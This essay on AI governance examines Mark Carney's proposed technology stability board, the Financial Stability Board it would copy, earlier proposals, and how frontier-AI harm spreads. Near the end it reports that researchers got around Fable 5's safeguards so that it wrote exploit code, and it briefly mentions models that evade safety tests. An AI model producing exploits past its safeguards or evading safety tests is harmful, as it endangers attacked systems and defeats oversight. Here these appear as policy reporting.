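# The Financial Stability Board as the model for Carney's proposed technology stability board

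## What did Carney propose, and who had suggested it before?

In September 2026, Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, proposed a technology stability board, an international body for artificial intelligence (AI). The board does not exist yet. Carney modeled it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body in Basel that monitors the world's financial system and coordinates its regulation but cannot bind its members. The G20, a group of large economies, created the FSB in 2009 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

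Carney proposed the board in an interview with Bloomberg News on Monday 14 September, describing it in little more than a sentence. Platt and Dobby (2026), in *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*, quote him as saying that "there's a need for coordination" and that a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense." He qualified this with "ultimately", which suggests a long-term goal more than a next step, and with "in our view", which suggests that he was speaking for his government. He also said that there was "an opportunity" and that it would mean "greater value creation and greater value delivery to people", though it is hard to tell from the quotation whether "it" was the board or AI in general.

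In the quoted remarks, Carney did not say who the members would be, what powers they would have, who would pay, which city would host the staff, or when any of this might happen. Nor did he say which parts of the FSB he wanted to copy. The FSB watches for weak points in the financial system, coordinates the committees that write detailed financial rules, and organises reviews in which officials from some countries examine the rules and supervision of another. "Along the lines of" could cover all of that work, or only the FSB's general form as a group of officials with a small staff and no treaty. Anyone who wants more detail has to infer it from the FSB.

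The interview took place during a debate about whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and other industry leaders had said that work on the most advanced systems must slow so that people do not lose control of them. Carney takes no side on that in his quoted remarks. Platt and Dobby also report that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wanted something more specific, with models tested in advance and an independent third party that no single country or company dominates. The idea of advance testing is Gomez's, not Carney's.

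### Frontier AI, the 2008 crisis and Carney's career

The systems at issue are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write prose, program a computer and answer chemistry questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the company Inflection AI, used the term in this sense in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They estimated that the frontier models of that year used five billion times the computing power of the leading models a decade earlier. This growth helps explain why only a few developers, the companies that train these models, work at the frontier. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, though it is no less capable than it was. A body monitoring frontier AI would therefore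 have to keep revising its list of models.

The 2008 financial crisis followed years of light regulation, through the 1990s and 2000s, in which banks and insurers grew very large. According to Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, the prevailing view was that self-interest and concern for reputation would restrain these firms. American lenders gave "subprime" mortgages to people with poor credit records, and banks bundled the loans into securities that investors bought all over the world. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, banks could not tell which other banks held the losses, and they became unwilling to lend to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, governments rescued other firms with public money, and a worldwide recession followed. The Financial Stability Forum, an international body,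 already had the task of assessing such dangers, but Fay and Medhora call it a "talk shop" with a limited membership, whose recommendations no country had to act on. The G20 turned it into the FSB, with a broader mandate and a larger permanent staff.

Carney was governor of the Bank of Canada during the crisis, when Canada avoided the bank failures seen in the United States. He then argued publicly for Basel III, a set of international reforms that require large banks to hold more capital against losses. Brownell (2025) writes in *What Mark Carney's government means for fintechs and financial regulation* that this advocacy led to his appointment as chair of the FSB in 2011. For most of his time there, he was also governor of the Bank of England. In speeches on financial technology during those years, he told London bankers in 2016 that the new firms should "neither be the Wild West nor strangled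 at birth", and warned a year later that financial innovations had often brought early booms, then unintended consequences, then busts.

In June 2026, before he proposed the board, Prime Minister Carney compared dependence on a few AI models with the links between banks in 2008, as The Next Web reported in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The board would be an institution for managing such risks, but he did not mention it in his main AI speech that month. In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he promised to expand Canada's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, so that it could evaluate models and track emerging risks. His international plans included discussing cloud and child safety standards at the coming G7 summit and forming a Sovereign Technology Alliance, beginning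 with Germany.

### After the interview: New York and Shenzhen

Carney attended the United Nations General Assembly the following week, but his office did not list AI among his aims for the trip. *Prime Minister Carney to attend 81st Session* (2026), which the office published on 17 September, lists economic and security partnerships, support for Ukraine, a two-state solution in the Middle East, ocean protection and UN reform. The office's account of the visit, *Prime Minister Carney advances collective security, climate, and peace priorities* (2026), mentions AI only in passing, as one of several shared challenges for Partners for Multilateralism, a coalition that Canada launched that week with the European Union, India, Brazil and others.

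The more substantial event was a joint statement on 22 September, in which Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, warned of "serious risks to safety and security" from frontier models. Carney signed for Canada. A Canadian Press story, BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), quotes the statement's central request that UN members explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

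I think we would need more evidence to read the statement as a fuller version of Carney's proposal.

Carney's proposal and the twenty signatories' proposal overlap on standards. The signatories also suggested verification, meaning checks that states and companies keep an agreement, and emergency meetings when capability thresholds are reached. Carney had mentioned neither to Bloomberg. The word "explore" also implies little commitment.

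The same story contains the best evidence that Carney pursued his idea in private. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met his foreign counterparts after Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The reporter describes the board's purpose as regulating AI, which is less precise than Carney's own wording, since the FSB regulates no one. Solomon said Canada was advocating alongside its partners for "regulation on AI safety and reliability", but suggested that the government was not taking the lead internationally.

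Carney returned to the subject in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, where AI was already on the agenda. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings, told reporters that members had held in-depth talks on AI and agreed on its safe use (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). On 17 November Carney met President Xi Jinping. The Canadian government's summary of the meeting records a promise to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance but mentions no coordinating body or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out.

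The next day Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop frameworks. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) lists the harms he had in mind as economic, biological, democratic and a threat to human dignity. He suggested that governments start by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents in which AI systems had caused or nearly caused harm. EconoTimes, which takes these suggestions from the news agency AFP, adds that AFP's report did not identify who would organise the work or how countries would take part.

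The technology stability board does not appear in EconoTimes' account of the summit. Carney may have left out the name because the audience included governments wary of new institutions, or he may have been describing early steps towards the board. His use of "ultimately" in September fits the second reading. So does his choice of steps, monitoring and the sharing of incidents, because existing safety institutes could begin both without a new organisation. Monitoring clearly parallels the FSB's work. Sharing incidents owes at least as much to aviation, where investigators publish what they learn from a crash so that other airlines can avoid similar ones.

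### What the proposal is not

Central bankers' work on AI is easy to confuse with Carney's idea because some of it bears the FSB's name. Part of that work concerns AI as a threat to the financial system. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and the FSB's current chair, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026) reports that he warned of risks to financial infrastructure from advanced AI and listed "stretched asset valuations" in AI among the markets' fragilities. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes his remark that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". That remark could also support Carney's proposal, but Bailey's concern was the financial system.

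Central bankers are also working on how banks use AI. In June the FSB called on financial institutions to build safeguards against AI-related risks, as PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports. In July Michelle Bowman, the senior official for bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, spoke at an event on the FSB's draft of sound practices for adopting AI. In *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) said she expected a final version before the end of the year. Concerns about how banks use AI often appear alongside concerns about its effect on financial stability. *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026), moves within a few lines from responsible adoption of AI in finance to the danger that "the next technology surprise" becomes a test of financial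 stability.

If a new model turned out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, Bailey would worry about an attack on a payment system. The sound practices would apply to a bank that had installed the model and let it work on the bank's own software. Carney's proposed body would take only its design from finance, and would cover the model itself wherever people use it, including in hospitals and power stations that no financial regulator oversees.

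### The Digital Stability Board

Others had proposed bodies modeled on the FSB before Carney did. He credits none of them in his quoted remarks, and as a former FSB chair he hardly needed a predecessor to think of the comparison. But the earlier proposals are useful because they include details he left out.

The oldest proposal comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Robert Fay, who had held senior posts at the Bank of Canada before joining CIGI, made it in a 2019 essay, "Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework", in the collection by Owen, Docquir and colleagues, *Models for Platform Governance*. The essay focused on large internet platforms such as Google and Facebook. In the 2021 paper, he and Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president, wrote that the platforms, like the banks of the 1990s, worked across borders,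 followed their own rules, and let few outsiders see how they operated. They argued that the G20, which had responded to the banking crisis by creating the FSB, should now create a Digital Stability Board to govern big data, AI and the platforms.

Fay and Medhora gave this board a working structure. A plenary, meeting at least once a year, would set objectives and oversee working groups in which governments, regulators, standard-setting bodies, civil society and the platforms themselves took part. The groups would report to the plenary and eventually to the G20. The board would have five tasks:

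- coordinate standards, regulations and policies for data and AI, on matters from privacy to electoral integrity;
- monitor how countries and companies carry them out, and feed the results into the reviews that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund already conduct;
- assess vulnerabilities and risks in the digital economy;
- try out new rules in "regulatory sandboxes", where firms test products or practices under a regulator's eye before the rules apply generally;
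- pass good practice on to other organisations and to countries with little capacity of their own.

It would first develop standards through a working group on data, on the grounds that law lags behind technology and voluntary standards tend to become law later. The paper also suggested an annual report on digital opportunities and risks.

They went beyond the FSB's model in two ways. They wanted peer review of the platforms as well as of countries, whereas the FSB's peer reviews examine governments' rules and supervision. They also held that nobody could assess vulnerabilities without access to the platforms' data and algorithms. They conceded that the platforms would fight this, but argued that it was no different in principle from what regulators of banks and medicines already demand. The comparison is fair for national regulators, which have statutory powers. An international board without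 a treaty would have no such powers, and would depend on national authorities to obtain the information and agree to share it. Any board that wanted to look inside a frontier model would face the same difficulty.

Supporters of the idea never quite agreed on membership. Jim Balsillie, the technology executive who founded CIGI, told a parliamentary committee in Ottawa that the committee's nine member countries and five others attending could be the founders (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). Slides from CIGI also proposed starting with a "coalition of the willing". Fay, in *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, wanted any country or organisation to be able to join. By 2021 he and Medhora had chosen the G20. Pascal Lamy and Bruno Liebhaberg also chose it in *Global governance for the digital ecosystems*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A coalition of like-minded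 states can start quickly, but it may begin without the countries where the largest companies are based. The G20 includes the United States and China, and either can hold up the process. Carney has not said which route he prefers.

The Digital Stability Board proposal is detailed, but it addresses a different concern from Carney's. The 2021 paper lists AI alongside disinformation, monopoly power and privacy. It does not mention models that evade safety tests or break into real computer systems, the behaviour that alarmed the twenty governments in September 2026.

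### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Bremmer and Suleyman came closer to Carney's subject in August 2023. They argued that AI rules covering only some countries leave everyone exposed, because software is easy to copy and steal, and a single dangerous model could do harm far from the country that failed to control it. They also argued that authorities should act before harm happens, since some of it might be irreversible. But a few private companies hold most of the knowledge needed to act, so they concluded that the companies must help make the rules and be bound by them, although states should keep the final veto.

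They called the approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential financial regulation, which covers the stability of the whole financial system, whereas older supervision covered one bank at a time. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), published by Bremmer's consulting firm, Eurasia Group, defines it as an effort to find and reduce systemic risks to global stability before they materialise, "without choking off innovation".

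A board on the FSB's pattern was only one of three institutions they asked for. The firm's one-page outline, Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), gives each a separate reason:

| Institution | Existing model | What it would do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence | The UN's climate science panel | Assess the state of AI and its risks, and report regularly | Governments need an accurate understanding of the technology |
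| Arms control-style regime | Cold War arms control | Monitor and verify key inputs such as advanced chips and data centres | The major powers need a way to contain a race |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | The FSB | Assess systemic vulnerabilities, coordinate action and respond to crises | AI will spread, and rogue actors may turn it into a weapon |

Like the FSB, the Geotechnology Stability Board would draw on national regulators and standard-setting bodies. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman considered as important to geopolitical stability as the biggest banks are to financial stability. They thought this direct contact would make it harder for companies to avoid rules by moving their legal home to a more lenient country.

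The essay proposes giving the board clear authority to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone has uploaded to the internet, or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB has no equivalent power and cannot direct anyone, so this part of the proposal is closer to an international regulator. It is also doubtful that the power would achieve much. The authors themselves note that Llama-1, which Meta released in early 2023, leaked to the internet within days, and once people have copied a file to their own machines, an order to remove the original does not remove their copies.

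Bremmer and Suleyman, who developed the FSB analogy at some length, divided the work into three parts. They assigned coordination and crisis response to a board modeled on the FSB, gave the scientific assessment of AI to a panel of experts, and proposed arms control to manage the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Carney has mentioned only the one board. If it is to do all of this work, it will have to be much more than an FSB for AI; otherwise, somebody else must do the rest. His Shenzhen suggestion of better monitoring, for example, could belong to either the expert panel or the stability board.

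The technoprudential argument also contains a tension that no division of labour removes. Eurasia Group held that macroprudential governance operates largely above normal politics because everyone recognises how important financial stability is as a public good, and that AI governance could do the same. But its essay also describes the United States and China as treating AI as a zero-sum contest, in which each fears the other's lead more than the technology itself. A board that needs every major power to take part cannot operate above this rivalry until both countries decide they have more to lose from an accident than from each other.

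## What is the Financial Stability Board, and what can it make a government do?

The FSB lacks the kind of power that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted for their board. Its members are free to ignore its recommendations or leave. Yet central bank governors and senior finance officials have kept meeting there since 2009, and their governments have put many of its recommendations into national law.

### From the Forum to the Board

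In October 1998 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank), how financial authorities could cooperate better across borders. The request followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the troubles of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund (Bourgey, Riesi and Rispal, 2024, *In 15 years, the Financial Stability Board has become the “guardian” of ...*).

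Tietmeyer (1999), in *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, found that plenty of institutions already existed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitored the world economy, the Basel Committee wrote rules for supervising banks, and other groups dealt with insurance, securities and payments. But none of them had the information or the capacity to assess the system as a whole. They also concentrated on the health of individual firms, although trouble at an unsupervised hedge fund could spread to other firms.

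"Sweeping institutional changes are not needed", he wrote. He proposed a forum that would meet about twice a year, with a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks. The forum would have 35 seats, 21 for officials from the G7 countries and 14 for international bodies.

The Financial Stability Forum first met in Washington in April 1999. Its participants included a few financial centres such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Switzerland, but not China, India or Brazil. Their exclusion became hard to defend when the 2008 crisis spread quickly to emerging economies, and Bourgey and colleagues give the Forum's narrow geography as the main reason for replacing it. Fay and Medhora criticise a different weakness, that no country had to act on the Forum's recommendations. The G20 only partly fixed this.

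The change came in the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), which the leaders issued in London on 2 April. A Financial Stability Board (2009) notice from the same day gives the details. The G20 countries that were not yet members became eligible to join, as did Spain and the European Commission. The FSB would keep the Forum's tasks of assessing vulnerabilities and helping authorities exchange information. It would also review the work of the standard-setting bodies, plan for the failure of large international firms, run "Early Warning Exercises" with the IMF, and set guidelines for supervisory colleges, in which supervisors from several countries jointly oversee one international bank. Membership now came with obligations, including periodic peer reviews.

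Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, was the FSB's first chair. Carney succeeded him and oversaw the next round of changes. In June 2012 the G20 leaders endorsed a revised Charter and agreed that the FSB should have its own legal personality. Carney said the FSB could now play "a more continuous and visible role in crisis prevention", Mondo Visione reported. In January 2013 the FSB became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, according to its *History of the FSB*.

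### The parts of the FSB

The Plenary, where every member is represented, makes all the FSB's decisions. It currently has 73 representatives, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. Of these, 59 come from 25 jurisdictions, which are the European Union and 24 countries or territories with their own financial authorities. Six more come from four international financial institutions, including the IMF and the World Bank, and eight come from six international committees and standard-setting bodies. Jurisdictions with large economies and active financial markets get more seats. The United States sends the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, while Indonesia sends its finance ministry and central bank. Companies have no seats, though the chair may invite them to particular sessions.

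The founders meant the Plenary for people who can commit their institutions, such as central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers. In practice, members often send someone more junior. In a speech the FSB published in July 2026, its secretary general, John Schindler, described a tendency to delegate "down to the lowest level that will be accepted". He urged members to send their principals when an issue was pivotal.

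The Plenary meets rarely. It held four meetings in the year to March 2026, two of them online, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026). Between meetings a smaller Steering Committee, under the same chair, guides the work and prepares options for the Plenary. Four standing committees do much of the rest:

| Standing committee | What it does | Chair |
|---|---|---|
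| Assessment of Vulnerabilities | Looks for weaknesses in the global financial system and proposes responses | Tiff Macklem, Bank of Canada |
| Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation | Fits policy projects together, looks for gaps between them and sets guidelines for supervisory colleges | Michelle Bowman, US Federal Reserve |
| Standards Implementation | Monitors whether members do what they agreed to do, and runs the peer reviews | Ryozo Himino, Bank of Japan |
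| Budget and Resources | Reviews the secretariat's budget and looks for other sources of money | Martin Schlegel, Swiss National Bank |

The first three committees correspond to monitoring, coordination and review, the three jobs Carney may have had in mind. All four chairs are national officials who do this work alongside their main jobs. Macklem is now governor of the Bank of Canada, as Carney was in 2008.

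Six regional groups, covering areas such as Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, connect FSB members with about 70 jurisdictions outside the FSB. Authorities in these groups exchange views on vulnerabilities, hear about the FSB's plans and encourage their neighbours to adopt its reforms. The groups have no part in the Plenary's decisions, but they let smaller countries express their views while keeping the FSB's membership small enough for a discussion.

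The FSB's secretariat in Basel had an average of 38 staff in the year to March 2026, most of them on secondment from member authorities. Its costs came to 15.2 million Swiss francs, 2.8% less than the year before. The BIS paid about 98% of that, and the IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority contributed staff worth the remainder. The BIS also provides offices, computers and administration free of charge, which the accounts leave out, so the FSB costs more to run than they show. The FSB owns no assets and has no employees of its own. Its staff have contracts with the BIS or with the institutions that lent them. An AI body of the same size would need either a host willing to provide similar support or regular payments from its members. The FSB's present agreement with the BIS runs only to January 2028.

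### What members promise

The Charter, which the Financial Stability Board (2012) revised while Carney was chair, sets the FSB's objectives as coordinating the work of national authorities and standard-setting bodies, promoting effective financial policies, and addressing vulnerabilities "in the interest of global financial stability". The FSB may also develop standards itself in areas that no other standard-setting body covers, or that cut across several of them.

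Under Article 6, member jurisdictions commit to do five things:

- pursue financial stability;
- keep their financial sectors open and transparent;
- implement international financial standards;
- undergo periodic peer reviews;
- take part in monitoring of how far they have carried out what they agreed.

These terms are not legally binding under Article 23 of the Charter: "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." Under the Articles of Association, as amended in June 2025 (Financial Stability Board, 2025), national law takes precedence over any decision of the association, and a member can withdraw at any time. A member can also recuse itself from work that is inconsistent with its "legal or policy frameworks". Because this includes policy, a member could recuse itself after a new government changed its priorities, even if no law had changed.

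Lawyers call rules like these, which states agree to follow but have no legal duty to, soft law. Most of international finance works this way, while trade is governed by treaties that members of the World Trade Organization have signed. Scott (2012), in *A Medium Term (5-10 Year) Vision for the Financial Stability Board*, reported on a comparison of 13 international organisations and called the FSB "a unique body" among them. He said its Charter was in effect an informal understanding between the members, and its decisions came from political consensus instead of legal powers.

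Scott spoke before the FSB became an association, but the change did not affect his point about powers, because it gave the FSB no authority over governments. In a June 2012 report to the G20, the FSB recommended becoming an association under Swiss law, on the understanding that the Charter would continue to govern its policy work. Legal personality allowed the FSB to sign the funding agreement with the BIS.

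Soft law lets officials agree on a recommendation without waiting for 25 legislatures to ratify it, and revise it when markets change. But a government that regrets its promise can quietly drop it. In March 2026, Bailey, the FSB's chair, said in published remarks that members had not yet achieved "full, timely, and consistent implementation" of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

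### What one objecting member can do

The Plenary decides by consensus and never votes. Under the Articles of Association, a decision passes if no member objects after having a proper opportunity to do so.

The *FSB Procedural Guidelines* (2021) explain how this works when the secretariat circulates a document in writing. Members normally have at least eight weekdays to comment, and the secretariat takes silence to mean that a member has no comments. Near the end of the process, members may still raise a "fatal flaw", an objection serious enough to hold up the text. If emails don't settle it, the secretary general may propose a call or a meeting. A member that still disagrees but does not want to block the decision can ask to have its view included in the meeting summary.

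On paper, then, a single objection can stop a report, a standard or the budget, and an objection from Indonesia counts for as much as one from the United States. Large economies have extra seats, which give them more voices in the room but no extra formal power over decisions, because the board does not vote. Much of the bargaining takes place outside the meetings. Schindler recalled a former chair who stressed that the most important work happened between sessions, when colleagues could speak candidly. He advised members who disliked a proposal to offer an alternative, since people who think something must be done will rarely agree to do nothing.

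Disagreement among its members has limited the FSB's work on climate change. In 2021 the FSB published a plan for coordinating international work on the financial risks of climate change, and the G20 welcomed it. Four years later, many members wanted to do more, while others thought the existing work was enough, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Roadmap for Addressing Financial Risks from Climate Change* (2025). The FSB nevertheless had no plans for significant new policy work on how supervisors should handle these risks, and it would decide each year which climate projects to undertake, "if any".

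The FSB did not name the members who wanted to stop. The Jerusalem Post linked the pause to the United States' withdrawal from several groups working on climate and finance. It also quoted Finance Watch, a Brussels think tank, as saying that the FSB was "backing down under pressure, especially from the US". Finance Watch campaigns for stronger rules and took no part in the discussions, so its account is not proof, but it does fit the US government's public position.

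Although the objectors could stop the FSB from acting as a group, other members could still act on their own. By September 2024, 17 FSB jurisdictions had added international standards on climate and sustainability reporting to their own requirements or were preparing to do so. The FSB would also keep sharing information among interested members, and China was to undergo a voluntary peer review focused on climate risk. An AI body with the same rule could probably keep working this way after a major power objected. But if the objector were the country where most of the leading developers are based, voluntary action by the others would achieve much less.

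Russia is still listed as a member, but the Financial Stability Board states in a footnote that Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate in FSB meetings at present". The Plenary decides on membership, but the Charter contains no procedure for expelling or suspending a member. If membership decisions require consensus, a member could presumably object to its own removal.

In his July speech, Schindler answered those who think international cooperation is dying, and mentioned Carney's remark about a "rupture in the world order". He conceded that the FSB had felt the effects, but said it had experienced "a change in consensus" rather than "a collapse of cooperation". When governments change, finance ministries bring new priorities to the FSB. He cited the FSB's draft practices for banks that use AI, and its work on making payments between countries cheaper and faster, as evidence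 that members still work together. When the FSB asked for volunteers to draw up national plans on payments, 29 jurisdictions agreed.

I find this persuasive as far as it goes. But almost every government wants faster payments, and the plans are voluntary. Some members did not want the climate work, and the new consensus was to do less of it. A body can survive this way for a long time, but it may be unable to deal with the risk that most worries the majority of its members.

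### Why governments comply at all

Part of the pressure to follow FSB recommendations comes from the G20, whose leaders created the FSB, endorsed its Charter and continue to give it tasks. A finance ministry that ignores a recommendation may be ignoring something that its own president or prime minister has approved. The FSB also reports to the leaders on whether members keep their commitments. But this pressure depends on the leaders' interest, and a new leader may care little about what a predecessor signed.

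The membership probably matters more. A bank in London has no reason to obey the FSB, but it must obey the Bank of England, whose officials sit in the Plenary. When those officials agree to a recommendation, they can apply it at home with powers they already have. They also helped write it, and people are more willing to carry out a policy they have shaped. The method works less well where a reform needs new legislation, because a central bank governor cannot promise that parliament will pass it.

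Markets also put pressure on governments. Brummer argues in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* that reputation, markets and international institutions make financial soft law more coercive than older theories of international law would predict. This pressure can reach countries that had no say in the rules. Jones and Zeitz list several reasons why regulators in these countries adopt international banking standards. Ready-made rules save them the expense of designing their own, and following accepted practice protects them from blame if a crisis comes. Adoption can also help their banks do business in the countries that wrote the standards.

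There is evidence against relying on outside pressure to make governments comply. Walker (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards*, studied financial codes in East Asia and found that pressure from markets, the IMF and the World Bank was often weak. Some governments adopted the rules on paper but continued to have serious failures in applying them. His study predates the FSB and its peer reviews, so it does not show that the present system fails. But investors can punish only the failures they know about, and they can tell more easily whether a country has passed a law than whether anyone enforces it.

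The last reason, and the one Schindler relied on most, is regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving business to wherever the rules are weakest. He argued that financial markets exist to trade risk, and that firms constantly repackage it and pass it on. If one country tightens its rules and another does not, the risk "migrates to the path of least resistance", which may be another country or a type of firm that supervisors do not watch closely. Vulnerabilities then build up where there is the least oversight.

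Suppose one country makes its banks hold more capital against a certain type of loan. A fund in a laxer country starts making the loans instead, with money it borrows from those banks. The banks no longer make the loans themselves, but they still lose money if the borrowers default and the fund fails. To protect itself, the first country needs the second to have a similar rule. This is why Schindler called a level playing field "a risk-management tool for the system as a whole".

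He allowed that a country might reasonably ignore other countries' rules if it lets no capital in or out, or if it is a developing country with hardly any firms of the kind in question. But most FSB members have open economies and large financial sectors, so he thought neither exception applied to them.

Schindler's argument explains why governments want common rules better than it explains why each government follows them. The laxer country in the example gains jobs and tax revenue from the fund immediately, while any losses also fall on other countries. Every member therefore has a reason to want strict rules elsewhere and some temptation to be lenient at home. The commitments to monitoring and peer review address that temptation by making leniency harder to hide from other members.

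### What an AI copy would need first

Tietmeyer could propose a small forum, and say that no sweeping changes were necessary, because the institutions that it would connect already existed. National supervisors could already give orders to banks, and international committees were already writing rules. The G20 later built the FSB on the same foundations. A technology stability board on this pattern would need three things in place before it could start:

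- National authorities with powers to coordinate. In each important country, some public body must have the legal power to obtain information from developers and to make them change what they do.
- Specialist rule-writers beneath it. The board would need counterparts to the Basel Committee, with enough technical knowledge to write detailed standards for frontier AI.
- A political sponsor. A group of leaders, including those of the countries where the main developers are based, must create the board, give it tasks and ask for the results.

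## Does harm from frontier AI spread the way a banking crisis does?

The G20 set up the FSB to deal with trouble that starts in one part of the financial system and spreads to the rest. Some harm from frontier AI spreads in a similar way, but some goes directly from a model, or from a person using it, to the victim. A board that looked only at the links between institutions would miss this direct harm.

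### What makes a risk systemic

In April 2009 the G20 leaders asked how a government could tell whether a bank, a market or a financial product was dangerous to the whole system. The IMF, BIS and FSB replied with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning the businesses and households that use those services.

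A fall in share prices that makes people poorer, or even causes a recession, is not systemic in this sense unless it also disrupts a financial service, for instance by weakening banks so much that they lend less. A failure inside the financial system is not systemic either if it never hurts anyone outside it. But the original shock can come from anywhere, including outside finance.

The definition is based on externalities, the harm that one firm's choices cause to others. Each bank weighs its own risks and returns, and has little reason to consider what its failure would do to everyone else. The same could be true of an AI developer deciding when to release a model.

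The guidance has three main criteria for judging how much a firm matters to the system: its size, how easily others could replace it, and how closely it is connected to them. It also covers shared exposures and confidence. Rearranged as ways for harm to spread, these ideas give four channels:

- direct exposure, where one firm's failure causes losses at the firms that lent to it or traded with it;
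- common exposure, where many firms hold the same assets or run the same kind of business, so that one shock hits them all;
- lack of substitutes, where nobody else can quickly provide what the failed firm provided;
- loss of confidence, where people who cannot tell which firms are sound pull their money out of all of them.

Size makes each of these worse, but a cluster of small firms can do as much damage as one large firm if they all get into trouble at once. The IMF, BIS and FSB also refused to draw a sharp line between systemic and harmless firms, because even a minor failure can start a panic in a weak economy.

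### Three banks and ten hospitals

An example with invented numbers shows how the channels combine. Banks A, B and C have capital of $4 million, $6 million and $5 million. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. B has lent $10 million to A, and C has lent $10 million to B. Each lender is last in line for repayment if its borrower fails.

A then loses $12 million on mortgages. Its capital covers $4 million, and the other $8 million falls on B. B's capital covers $6 million of that, leaving C with a $2 million loss. Two banks have failed through direct exposure, but C survives with $3 million of capital because the loss shrank at each step.

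C also owns $40 million of mortgage securities. After two bank failures, investors sell such securities and the price falls by 10%. C loses another $4 million, which is more than its remaining capital, and fails as well. It could have survived either loss alone. Frightened depositors might have made it fail even sooner by withdrawing their money and forcing it to sell securities at a low price. If C was the only bank that handled wages for local employers, their workers would not get paid, even if they had no dealings with A.

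Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI model to read scans, again with invented numbers. Each hospital has 200 scans a day. Without the model, its doctors can read only 120, which leaves 80 unread. A hospital whose model is working can take 10 extra scans a day from its neighbours.

If a cable fault cuts one hospital off from the model, the other nine can take up to 90 scans between them, so none go unread. If the developer's service fails, all ten hospitals lose the model at once, none has room to help the others, and 800 scans a day go unread. The backlog therefore grows out of proportion to the number of hospitals affected.

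The backlog arose because the hospitals all depended on the same developer's model and had no substitute, not because one hospital passed its trouble to another. If five of them had bought a different developer's model, an outage at the first developer would leave 400 scans unread each day. The five unaffected hospitals would take 50 of those, leaving a backlog of 350 a day, less than half of what it was when all the hospitals used one developer.

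Hospitals would notice an outage, but they might not notice a faulty update that makes the model miss one type of tumour. All ten hospitals would then make the same mistake, and a second opinion from another of them may repeat it. The Bank of England has a similar concern about AI in trading. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank's tests would focus on "herding", in which many traders make the same move at once.

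### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An outage prompted Carney's comparison with 2008. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it turned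 off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

A report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, led to the order. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, including several from competitors, so others can repeat the comparison.

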